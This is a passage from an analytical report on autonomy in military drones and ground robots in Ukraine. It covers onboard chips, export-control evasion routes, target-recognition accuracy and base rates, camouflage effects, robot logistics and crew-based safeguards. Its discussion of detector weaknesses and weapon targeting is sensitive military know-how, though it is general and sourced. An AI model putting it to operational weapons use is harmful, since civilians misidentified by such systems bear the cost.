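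Small models are cheaper, and they can also be more accurate. Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry team that analyses drone footage, found that several specialised models were much more accurate than one general model. The specialised models work well on the kinds of footage their developers prepared them for, but they are less useful when something unexpected appears.

### How fast the limit is easing

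NVIDIA's advertised figures suggest very rapid progress:

| Jetson module | Advertised operations per second | Memory | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 67 trillion | 8 GB | Now |
| Orin Nano 2 | 78 trillion | 8 GB | First half of 2027 |
| AGX Orin | 275 trillion | 64 GB | Now |
| Thor T3000 | 865 trillion (4-bit) | 32 GB | Early 2027 |
| AGX Thor (T5000) | 2,070 trillion (4-bit) | 128 GB | Now |

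NVIDIA describes Thor as having over 7.5 times the computing power of AGX Orin. But Thor's figure is for very low-precision operations and applies only when the chip can skip many zeros. Xu and colleagues list half as many operations without the skipping, and a quarter as many at 8-bit precision.

Running the same model on both generations gives a better comparison. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that π0.5, an open robot model, took 310 milliseconds per calculation on a Jetson Orin and 127 on Thor, so Thor was about 2.4 times as fast. An aircraft moving at 30 metres per second would fly about 9 metres during one calculation on Orin and about 4 on Thor.

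Advertised operation counts can also understate progress. The Orin Nano 2's count is only 16 per cent higher than its predecessor's, yet NVIDIA (2026) promises twice the performance, partly because of faster memory. The T3000 has less than half the T5000's count but the same memory speed. According to Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules*, NVIDIA says the T3000 performs similarly to the T5000 at roughly half the size and power. Both claims come from the seller, but they fit the evidence that memory often limits these computers' performance.

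Better software has helped at least as much as new chips. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster than its unoptimised version on the same Thor hardware, and another model 2.6 times faster. The models are improving too. NVIDIA's head of robotics says small and medium models now match the accuracy of the previous year's largest. If that is even roughly right, an onboard computer can become more capable without new hardware.

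Progress is slower for the cheapest drones. The Orin Nano 2, the module in the table best suited to them, still has 8 gigabytes of memory. It is not expected to go on sale until 2027, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 For Edge AI Robotics* (2026). The Indian Express' *Nvidia unveils Jetson Thor T3000, T2000 modules to accelerate robotics* reports soaring memory prices, which make it more expensive to put a large model on an expendable aircraft.

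### Which tasks still need more computing

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Skills, such as holding an aircraft level, are the easiest to automate because sensors give constant feedback, and rule-based tasks are the next easiest. Tasks where no rule quite fits are harder. For example, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 had to imagine how each option would turn out. Expert judgement under severe uncertainty is the hardest to automate.

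Computing power no longer prevents a system from following a chosen object, since a module costing $50 to $100 can do it. Recognising a few familiar types of vehicle takes more processing but can still be done on cheap hardware. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a small and freely available recognition network. A faster chip may not fix such software's recognition errors.

Computing power may still limit a drone's ability to interpret an unfamiliar scene. In 2018, Chatham House thought this kind of reasoning was beyond computers. Large models have since weakened that claim, so it now matters more whether a capable model can run on board. *From Traditional Automation to Embodied Wireless Intelligence* (2026) says an AGX Orin can already run image-and-language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. But the paper is about equipment for mobile phone base stations, which doesn't have to be carried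 in flight and only needs an update every half-second to two seconds.

Judging context also requires remembering what happened earlier. If people are loading crates onto a truck, it may take minutes of watching to tell whether the crates hold ammunition or food. Jiang and colleagues estimate that keeping the last 100 sets of camera images in memory would slow Thor from 19 decisions a second to 8, and keeping 1,000 would slow it to about one.

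One decision a second might be enough for a drone that is still circling. Computing is probably no longer the main obstacle to attempting an interpretation on such a drone, especially a large one. It is a much firmer limit on a $300 drone in its final dive. A proportionality judgement also depends on facts that the camera cannot see, such as how much destroying the truck would help the attacker, and even unlimited computing would not supply them.

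### Export controls

If autonomy depends on chips, governments could try to limit it by controlling who can buy them. The United States and its allies have restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia, most strictly since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Ukrainian specialists have found NVIDIA Jetson Orin developer kits in a Shahed-136 and a V2U, and an older Jetson in a drone made by the Russian company ZALA. These are ordinary commercial products. NVIDIA advertises the kits to students for coursework and says that more than 3 million developers use its robotics software.

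Bondar examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and identified 705 drone parts that could support AI. American companies made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, which shows that Western parts still reach Russian factories. The data do not show how many Russian drones use AI, because they cover only parts that Ukraine recovered and listed, and include every processor that could in theory run it.

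Bondar also reports that direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, while shipments through China and Hong Kong rose. Indian companies, which can export such goods under Indian law, became another important source. The United States has sanctioned some of them, but this has limited effect while other routes stay open.

The controls have had some effect. Bondar says sanctions have constrained Russia's AI industry by limiting its access to advanced chips, which matter most for training large models. The sanctions may also make onboard computers more expensive or harder to buy in quantity, though the computers found in wrecked drones are not enough to tell by how much. None of the Jetsons Bondar names is a Thor. The controls could be the reason, but Thor is also new and uses too much power for most small drones.

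Export controls do little to limit the kind of autonomy that armies use most. The Molniya's simple tracker needs little computing power, and its builders chose civilian electronics partly because such parts are hard to restrict. Ukrainian companies have also put cheap guidance modules into serial production, even though China bans the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine.

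## Sensors and target recognition

Automatic target recognition software finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. A drone that has lost its radio link needs this software to choose a target on its own. A faster onboard computer cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, and it does little to improve software trained on unsuitable images.

### From light to a label

A camera lens focuses light onto a chip covered in millions of tiny detectors, each of which records brightness as a number. The software receives a grid of these numbers, one or more for each pixel. According to CSIS, it then scans the grid for anything of interest (detection), estimates what each candidate most likely is, such as a vehicle or a person (classification), and follows it from frame to frame (tracking).

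Many current detectors are neural networks that find and classify objects in one pass. Engineers train them on pictures in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it. Given a new picture, the network produces its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "military vehicle, 0.87". The score reflects how closely the pixels resemble patterns that carried that label in training. In a scene unlike the training pictures, the true chance that the label is right may be much lower than 87 per cent. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the drone's computer compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

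Engineers also choose a threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it. A low threshold catches more real targets but also more tractors and delivery vans. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, describes this as a balance between recall, the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision, the share of flagged objects that really are targets. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless every real target scores higher than everything else.

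### Range and pixels

In March 2025 CSIS reported that recognition ranges in Ukraine had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that recognises a tank at 1 kilometre can lock on well outside the range of a portable jammer, whereas at 300 metres it has almost entered that range. But the recognition ranges come from the same interviews as the success rates for terminal guidance, and CSIS gives no error rates for them, so a system that recognises vehicles at 2 kilometres may still misidentify many of them.

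Distant targets are hard to recognise because they cover few pixels. At 1 kilometre, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers an area about 1,155 metres across. If its pictures are 1,920 pixels wide, a vehicle 7 metres long is only about 12 pixels long. It would be about 39 pixels long at 300 metres and 6 at 2 kilometres. Many detectors also shrink the picture before processing it, to save computing. At a width of 640 pixels, the vehicle 1 kilometre away would be just 4 pixels long, which is too few to show a turret or a red cross.

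A zoom lens with a 10-degree field of view would make the same vehicle about 77 pixels long at 1 kilometre, but the picture would cover ground only 175 metres across, so the drone would have to search the area piece by piece.

### How detectors perform on unfamiliar military footage

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well freely available detectors work on military scenes in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The researchers came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, other institutes and several European defence companies. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway, showing tanks, howitzers, cars and people, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The footage was new and private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

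The detectors had learned mainly from everyday photographs. Their task was fairly easy in one respect, because they only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", without telling a tank from a family car. The best score on aerial footage was still only 27.1 out of 100, from a detector with extra training on civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities. Without that training, it scored 17.5.

The score is average precision, which combines how many objects the software finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes fit, so a score of 27.1 does not mean the software found 27.1 per cent of the objects. Scores varied greatly with object size. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10 for objects seen from the air that were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, but every detector without the extra training scored at least 58 for people who appeared large in the picture.

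Some of the low scores make the problem look worse than it is. People had drawn boxes around the whole tank, including the gun barrel, and the software sometimes found the tank but lost points because its box left out the barrel. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so differences between the two views may be partly due to location.

The detectors included YOLOv5, which the Russian V2U drone reportedly runs. Its large version scored 15.4 on images taken from the air, or 18.5 after the extra training. The V2U's builders have presumably trained their copy on military images, so these scores don't measure the drone's accuracy. They do show that downloading a good detector is not enough, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

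### Weather and darkness

Fog scatters light and reduces the contrast between a vehicle and the field behind it. At night, an ordinary camera collects so little light that random noise can hide small details. *ARMOR* (2026) tested detectors on aerial pictures with simulated bad weather, and confidence fell in every one. When confidence falls, more real targets fall below the detection threshold. An engineer can lower the threshold to get them back, but this also causes more false alarms.

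Other sensors avoid some of these problems. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so it works in the dark. The one on Skydio's X10D reconnaissance drone can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned. But CSIS lists fog, rain and snow as problems for infrared sensors too. Radar can form images through cloud and at night, but the images contain grainy noise, and tall objects can appear to lean over their surroundings.

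Ukraine also detects aircraft by sound, using a network called Zvook whose microphones and recognition software can pick out drones up to 4.8 km away, with a reported false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software. Sound works well for detecting engines in an otherwise quiet sky, but it would be much less useful for telling an army lorry from a farmer's.

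### Camouflage and decoys

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects an object detector. They trained it on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and tested it on seven of those types. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting, at 60.4.

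These were mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground, with the vehicle still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as one model of tank from another. A small, distant vehicle under a net would be harder for a drone to find, but the drone might not need to identify the exact type.

The team then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto the training pictures. Training on these raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, without reducing performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even covering parts of the training pictures with plain black bars raised the score to 62.6, apparently because the detector learned to cope with a partial view. Engineers can therefore easily reduce the effect of camouflage, at least when they know what kind to expect. However, Stein and colleagues tested only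 one detector, and an enemy can switch to a different kind of camouflage net.

If target recognition software labels an inflatable decoy "tank", it has matched the shape correctly, but a drone sent to attack it is still wasted. CSIS is inconsistent about how well AI copes with such deception. Its summary says the software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but its list of current problems says both confuse algorithms and operators. It gives no figures for either claim.

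### The supply of training data

Unfamiliar scenes also cause problems for civilian image recognition. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva and Remer, 2026) tested four recognition networks on 84,835 pictures of vehicles from seven Brazilian datasets, using simple questions such as whether a picture showed the front or the rear. Changing the kind of camera setting affected the results more than changing the network did. Suitable pictures may therefore help a developer more than the newest network would.

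Most armies have few suitable images for training target recognition, but Ukraine has a great many. In March 2026 it opened its collection to allies for training AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. By September, up to 12 British defence companies were to train models on 5 million frames without taking the data out of Ukraine's protected system, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering the data for decision support.

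This should ease the shortage that Liezenga and colleagues describe, especially for Russian vehicles on Ukrainian ground, but it may help less in a desert or a crowded port. Frames from the same flight also look similar, so the 5 million frames show far fewer different scenes. The collection goes out of date as the enemy adopts new vehicles and disguises, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models between missions (a weapon that kept learning after launch would raise separate problems).

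### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones (2 per cent of 980), so about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, even though both error rates seem low.

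In general, if a share *p* of the vehicles is military, and the software flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, the civilian vehicles are so numerous that even a small *f* produces many mistakes. The same software gives very different results in different places:

| Vehicles in the area | Military vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
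|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 19 | About 200 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 20 | 19 | About 2 | 92% |

Narrowing the search area reduces the share of wrong targets only if it excludes a larger proportion of civilian vehicles than of military ones. A commander with good intelligence about one forest track can achieve that. Halving the area at random would leave the share about the same.

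Raising the threshold can help too. If the software found only 80 per cent of the military vehicles but wrongly flagged just 0.2 per cent of the others, it would flag 16 military vehicles and about 2 civilian ones in the area with 1,000. The army would miss four targets instead of one. Camouflage makes the flags less reliable. If it cut detection to 60 per cent at the original threshold and left the false alarms unchanged, only 12 of about 32 flagged vehicles would be military.

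A second sensor helps less than it might seem to, because two sensors seldom make their mistakes independently. If they did, and each had the original error rates, both would wrongly flag the same civilian vehicle only 0.04 per cent of the time, and about 98 per cent of the vehicles that both flagged would be military. But a civilian lorry with a long pipe on its roof may look like a rocket launcher to two cameras, and in every frame that either takes.

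### What the image leaves out

Even a perfect detector would only identify the type of object in view, and the duty of distinction depends on more than that. One Ukrainian recognition kit, ZIR, can lock on to vehicles from 1 km away, and CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans among the target types it identifies. Including them has a military reason, since soldiers use ordinary cars, but an operator can't tell from the label "car" whether the vehicle is carrying soldiers to the front or a family away from it.

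Michael Horowitz, who helped oversee the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, gives an older example in his interview with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a missile at a suspected enemy radar, and the missile later switches on its seeker by itself, finds a radar and destroys it. The radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital, and the seeker could work perfectly and still have no information about the building.

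Identifying lawful targets is even harder when they are people. *What Comes After Geneva?*, by Reed, a writer trained in military policing, describes a discussion at a drone school near Kyiv about attacks on medical evacuations. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a uniform and a rifle do not prove that someone is a lawful target. An infantryman who helps carry a stretcher gains no protection by doing so, but the wounded person on it is protected. Reed doubts that an operator can reliably make these distinctions through a narrow video feed under time pressure.

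Better images would help software detect visible signs such as raised hands, a white flag or a red cross, which developers could train it to look for. Other relevant facts do not appear in an image. Reed once entered Ukraine as a civilian, carrying a drone to fly, in a vehicle normally used for humanitarian work. Reed points out that no short video could have established whether this counted as taking part in the fighting. The expected harm nearby is often invisible too, since a camera above a house cannot show how many people are in the cellar. An operator may know about them from a neighbour's phone call or an earlier flight, but an operator who has only the video can judge the harm little better than the software can.

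### Human error and machine error

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute, argues for human judgement by describing a case in which it failed. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

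The sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to identify a half-seen figure as one, and a second team that hears the first report may look for evidence that confirms it. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and wants machines to inform such decisions without making them.

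Human judgement provided clear accountability that day, but not accuracy. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his platoon leader's own. The essay argues more broadly that software cannot infer intent on a crowded street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. That is a good reason to distrust a machine there, but people misread such scenes too. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

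CNA's figure describes the causes of the casualties. It does not show how often soldiers identified people correctly or held their fire, so it is not an error rate. But it supports the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's (2023) complaint that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, compares two engagements in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps had produced the wrong coordinates and reviewers missed the mistake. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller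 on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but that information never reached the colleague talking to the pilots, and one investigation counted 130 human errors.

Cummings concludes that guided missiles already hit fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than pilots do, and that the remaining mistakes come from the people who choose the target or enter its position. Cummings judged the computer vision of 2019 far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets, since networks could misidentify even a bus lying on its side. People were better but still made many errors. Cummings would therefore require proof that a weapon for such targets is significantly better than humans in similar circumstances, and thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that met this standard.

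The examples do not fit this division neatly. Better recognition would not have prevented the embassy bombing, because the bomb hit the place people had chosen. It might have prevented the Black Hawk shootdown, since telling two kinds of helicopter apart against an open sky is the sort of narrow visual task that software can learn. Ramos also expects machines to do better in the open sky than in a street. Clutter in the scene may therefore matter as much as whether the target moves.

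Computer vision has improved since 2019, but tests by Stein and by Liezenga and their colleagues show that unfamiliar conditions still cause large drops in performance. Both teams tested only software, so their results don't show whether a tired soldier would have done better with the same pictures. A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, with realistic numbers of civilians, and count how often each correctly held fire.

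A comparison of human and machine errors would also have to allow for how errors spread. An exhausted platoon leader may make a mistake that the leader of the next platoon would not. If an army installs the same faulty recognition software on 10,000 drones, all of them can misidentify the same kind of lorry until someone notices and retrains the software.

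## Movement, energy and physical handling

Even a drone with perfect recognition software needs someone to fit its warhead, charge its battery and carry it to its launch point. Most of this work is physical and varies from one machine to the next, which makes it hard to automate.

### Who works behind one drone strike

According to CSIS, a strike by an ordinary first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video, takes three to six people. A typical mission has a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

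Software could replace some of these jobs more easily than others. Terminal guidance already does part of the pilot's work, and a program could watch the feeds, but the engineer has to handle every drone before it flies, however autonomous it is.

A long-range drone may need no pilot on the way to a refinery, but it still needs people on the ground to bring it to the launch site. Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes soldiers stopping a truck beside a field and unloading a drone that can fly 800 to 1,200 miles.

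### Batteries, loads and mud

Drones that explode on arrival don't need to be recovered or repaired, but ground robots often make many trips, so they need recovery, repairs and a lot of energy.

A kilogram of petrol holds around 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of lithium-ion battery. Engines waste most of that energy, but petrol still delivers far more usable energy per kilogram. Many ground robots are electric anyway, partly because quiet motors help them survive near the front.

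The energy a robot needs to drive somewhere is roughly its weight, times the resistance of the ground as a fraction of that weight, times the distance. Suppose a loaded robot has a mass of 600 kg and a 5 kilowatt-hour battery. If a firm road resists it with 2 per cent of its weight, the battery could in theory take it about 150 km. In soft mud, where resistance might be 20 per cent, the range would be about 15 km, and less after motor losses and the radio's power use.

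Ground robots can carry far more than small aircraft. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that ground robots usually carry 200–300 kg, while the V2U, a small aircraft, carries a warhead of up to 3 kg.

Most ground robots last only about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots: Ukraine deploys unmanned weapons in war tactics* (2026). The best-known exception is a Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a machine gun, which defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Its operator was about 10 km away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). But TechRadar's *Not 300 but almost* reports that the robot left its post every two days so that a crew 4 km from the front could change its batteries, service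 the gun and reload it. That works out to about 22 visits.

Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier whose unit sent one Termit supply robot on 18 trips in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move. The trips averaged about five hours, and the robot was moving for only about 12 per cent of the month.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only machines. The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*, based on interviews with the brigade's officers, describes an assault by around 30 drones, with fewer than 100 soldiers working as pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff. Boyer (2025), in *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, counts more than 50 machines, which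 may include reconnaissance drones. The brigade therefore needed up to two or three people for each machine, depending on the count.

Each drone had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places while watching a shared video feed. Some drove ground robots carrying explosives or machine guns, while others flew attack drones and bombers. Boyer, a US Army analyst, writes that Ukraine also paired its machines with AI targeting software that needed little human intervention. But Boyer's source for this is a March 2025 survey by CSIS, which reports that people operated the robots at Lyptsi manually from a distance, so there is little reason to think software chose any of the targets.

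The attack lasted an hour or two, but the brigade rehearsed it three times and began moving machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer said that planners mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images, because a crater or trench can stop a ground robot. They updated the maps almost daily, since one rainstorm could change the ground.

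Russian fire destroyed none of the machines, but two ground robots got stuck in mud, one during the mission and the other, which had a gun turret, on the way back. Boyer lists both as lost, though The Counteroffensive reports that soldiers later recovered the first.

Infantry rushed in as soon as the robots had driven the defenders out of the Russian position. The American general Curtis Taylor, quoted in The Debrief's *Ukraine Says It Captured a Russian Position Using Only Unmanned Systems*, said the soldiers had to move "very quickly" to hold the ground. The robots could not occupy it for weeks on end.

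### The position announced in April 2026

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. The 3rd Assault Corps, cited in dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*, says one of its units carried out the operation in the summer of 2025, after infantry had twice failed to take a fortified dugout and suffered losses.

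The unit sent four ground robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives. The first blew up the entrance, and the Russian defenders took cover inside. A second stopped at the entrance. The surviving Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering and showed it to the cameras. Drones then led two prisoners to Ukrainian lines. Infantry occupied the area 15 to 20 minutes later without firing a shot.

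The claim "without infantry" is therefore true of the assault but not of holding the position. The brigade makes a narrower claim than Zelensky, calling this the first robotic assault to take prisoners without infantry (The Straits Times, *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*). Experts told The Moscow Times that the announcement was mainly a public relations move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). Ukraine was indeed hoping to sell such systems abroad or trade them for weapons.

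The vehicles were remotely controlled, which probably saved the two prisoners. A person watching the video could read the cardboard sign and hold the second robot back. Software trained only to find soldiers and dugouts would not have responded to the sign.

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". A system is unmanned if nobody is aboard, but autonomous only if people have handed decisions over to it. In February 2026, Khartiia operators in a city far from the front attacked a school in Kupiansk that Russian troops were using, with robots that people drove throughout. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is the opposite case, since it fires by itself aboard a crewed ship.

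Robot assaults have become more common since. The commander of the unit that took the dugout counts more than 50 similar operations, while a source in the same unit told AFP there had been over 100, apparently including attacks on shelters and command posts. They do not always work. Russian channels claim to have repelled 28 ground robots near Lyman in late October 2026, although Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) notes that neither the number nor the outcome is confirmed.

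### What the 22,000 missions were

The Decoder also reports that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) puts the total for the same period at nearly 24,500.

Nearly all the missions seem to have been deliveries and evacuations. The ministry refers to "combat and logistical missions", but the tasks it names are carrying ammunition, other logistical support and moving the wounded. *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026) gives monthly figures from the same military database, including 9,072 for March, and describes them all as logistics and evacuation. Deccan Herald instead says the March missions were carried out by robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. That is almost certainly a mistake, because it would count thousands of supply runs as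 attacks.

Later evidence supports this. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), a co-founder of Tencore, which makes the Termit, says that "a very small number" of its robots fight. Ukraine's ground drones completed 31,398 missions in October, and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes the vast majority as simple logistics runs. These figures are good evidence that robots have taken over dangerous journeys, but they provide very little evidence about machines deciding whom to attack.

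### Why driving is harder to automate than flying

Above the trees, a drone meets few obstacles. It can fly straight from one waypoint to the next, and drifting a metre off course seldom matters, whereas a ground robot that drifts a metre may end up in a ditch. The robot's software has to assess every stretch of ground ahead, including things a camera shows badly, such as how deep a puddle is or whether the mud will bear 600 kg. The camera also sits low, so grass or a bank of earth can hide a crater until the robot is almost in it. Human operators work around these limits by watching the route from a drone overhead.

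RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) compares autonomous ground navigation to driverless taxis, which need enormous effort even with traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings. Battlefields have neither, and RAND adds that navigating them takes a huge amount of processing, so the limits on onboard computing apply here too. In March 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous ground navigation.

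Ground robots can stop while they compute what to do next. A parked robot uses very little battery power, whereas a quadcopter drains its battery while it hovers. This advantage is smaller near the front, because a stationary robot in the open is an easy target for enemy drones.

RAND says the autonomy ground robots have tends to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. CSIS describes recognition modules that companies can fit to gun turrets on ground vehicles. Software may therefore be able to pick targets for a ground robot well before it can drive one. A robot that a person has to steer into position could still be an autonomous weapon if its gun then fires, without further human input, at whatever matches a target profile.

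### Factory robots and humanoids

Factory robots move parts quickly and precisely for years because engineers have removed most of the difficulties that military robots face. The engineers bolt the robot to a level floor, run it on mains power, and deliver each part in nearly the same position. When the robot breaks down, a technician can walk over to it.

Servicing damaged ground robots is harder to automate. A technician may have to clean mud off the chassis, then find and solder one broken wire, and the next robot will have a different fault. Khartiia's technicians do this kind of work and upgrade their machines after nearly every mission. Some other chores are much easier to automate because designers can make them the same every time. Docking stations that recharge a drone between flights already exist, and in September 2026 the 3rd Army Corps described heavy drones carrying ground robots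 into the Russian rear.

A humanoid robot, with legs and hands, might in principle climb over obstacles that stop a wheeled vehicle and also do the technician's work. It would use more energy, since its motors have to work just to keep it upright, and it would have more joints that can break. RAND points out that crossing difficult terrain in a filmed demonstration is very different from crossing broken ground under fire, and that most military ground robots keep their wheels or tracks because these are simple, cheap and easy to find spares for. Infantry can still climb, jump and wade better than robots can.

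An army needs to know how often a robot fails and who fixes it, but a demonstration shows only that the robot can do something once. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* asks how many robots complete the mission and return, and how many soldiers each needs for operation and maintenance. War on the Rocks adds repair time. These would be good tests for humanoids too. Humanoids that each needed their own technician would not reduce staffing much.

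### Crews limit how many machines fight

"So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, a commander with Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said of ground robots in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*. How much they have reduced risk is uncertain. Modern War Institute writes that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent, citing the Ukrainian General Staff. War on the Rocks attributes what looks like the same figure to a 2024 General Staff model that estimated what systematic use of robots could achieve. If the figures are the same, the 30 per cent is a forecast, which is much weaker evidence than a count of casualties.

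The need for crews limits how many machines an army can use at once. If each strike takes four people, 600 people can carry out 150 strikes at a time. Software that replaced the pilot would raise this to 200. To go much higher, the army would have to automate the other jobs too, or have each person handle many drones. An engineer who needs ten minutes to prepare a drone can prepare only six an hour, even if the drones fly themselves.

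Ukraine is increasing the number of ground robots it can use by buying more and training more operators. It contracted more than 22,000 robots in roughly the first half of 2026, and 167 military units used them in March, up from 67 the previous November. Its defence ministry still reports a need for trained operators.

However, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that losses of ground robots are forcing Russia to put troops and armour back into supply runs. The General Staff's own tally is only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022, so the figure of over 4,000 may include machines that were hit but not destroyed. The effect is plausible at either figure, since troops have to carry the ammunition when there aren't enough robots.

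None of this gives the crew control over what a particular machine attacks. In the "Terminator" test that Kokhanovskyy described, people had to prepare and launch all ten quadcopters, but after the launch they had no more say over the targets than anyone else. A smaller crew can launch fewer weapons in a day, which limits the harm from a faulty or unlawful weapon but does not make the weapon better at distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones.

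### Crews could also refuse

People whose work an army needs can refuse to do it. This safeguard is separate from the limit on how many people are available, which applies even if everyone is willing. If enough engineers refused to arm a weapon they thought unlawful, they could stop a whole campaign, rather than the single strike an operator stops by rejecting a target.

However, whether a crew refuses depends on what it knows. The same ground robot may carry water one day and explosives the next, and a mechanic who replaces its motor may never learn what it carries. An engineer who fits a warhead to a drone knows that it will attack something but may not know what. At Kupiansk, the drivers knew most about the target, but they were in a city far from the people who readied the robots.

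Refusal also works as a safeguard only if it comes before launch and the army cannot replace the person who refuses. Better software weakens this safeguard by making operators easier to replace. CSIS reported in 2025 that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had required extensive practice. A commander can therefore replace such an operator within a day. An experienced robot technician is harder to replace but often knows less about the target.

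## How industry keeps automated machines under human control

Chemical plants have run largely under automatic control for decades. Their owners restrict what the controller can do, rather than depending on a worker to notice a problem and refuse to carry on. They also install a second, much simpler system that shuts the process down if a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing.

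### A reactor that gets too hot

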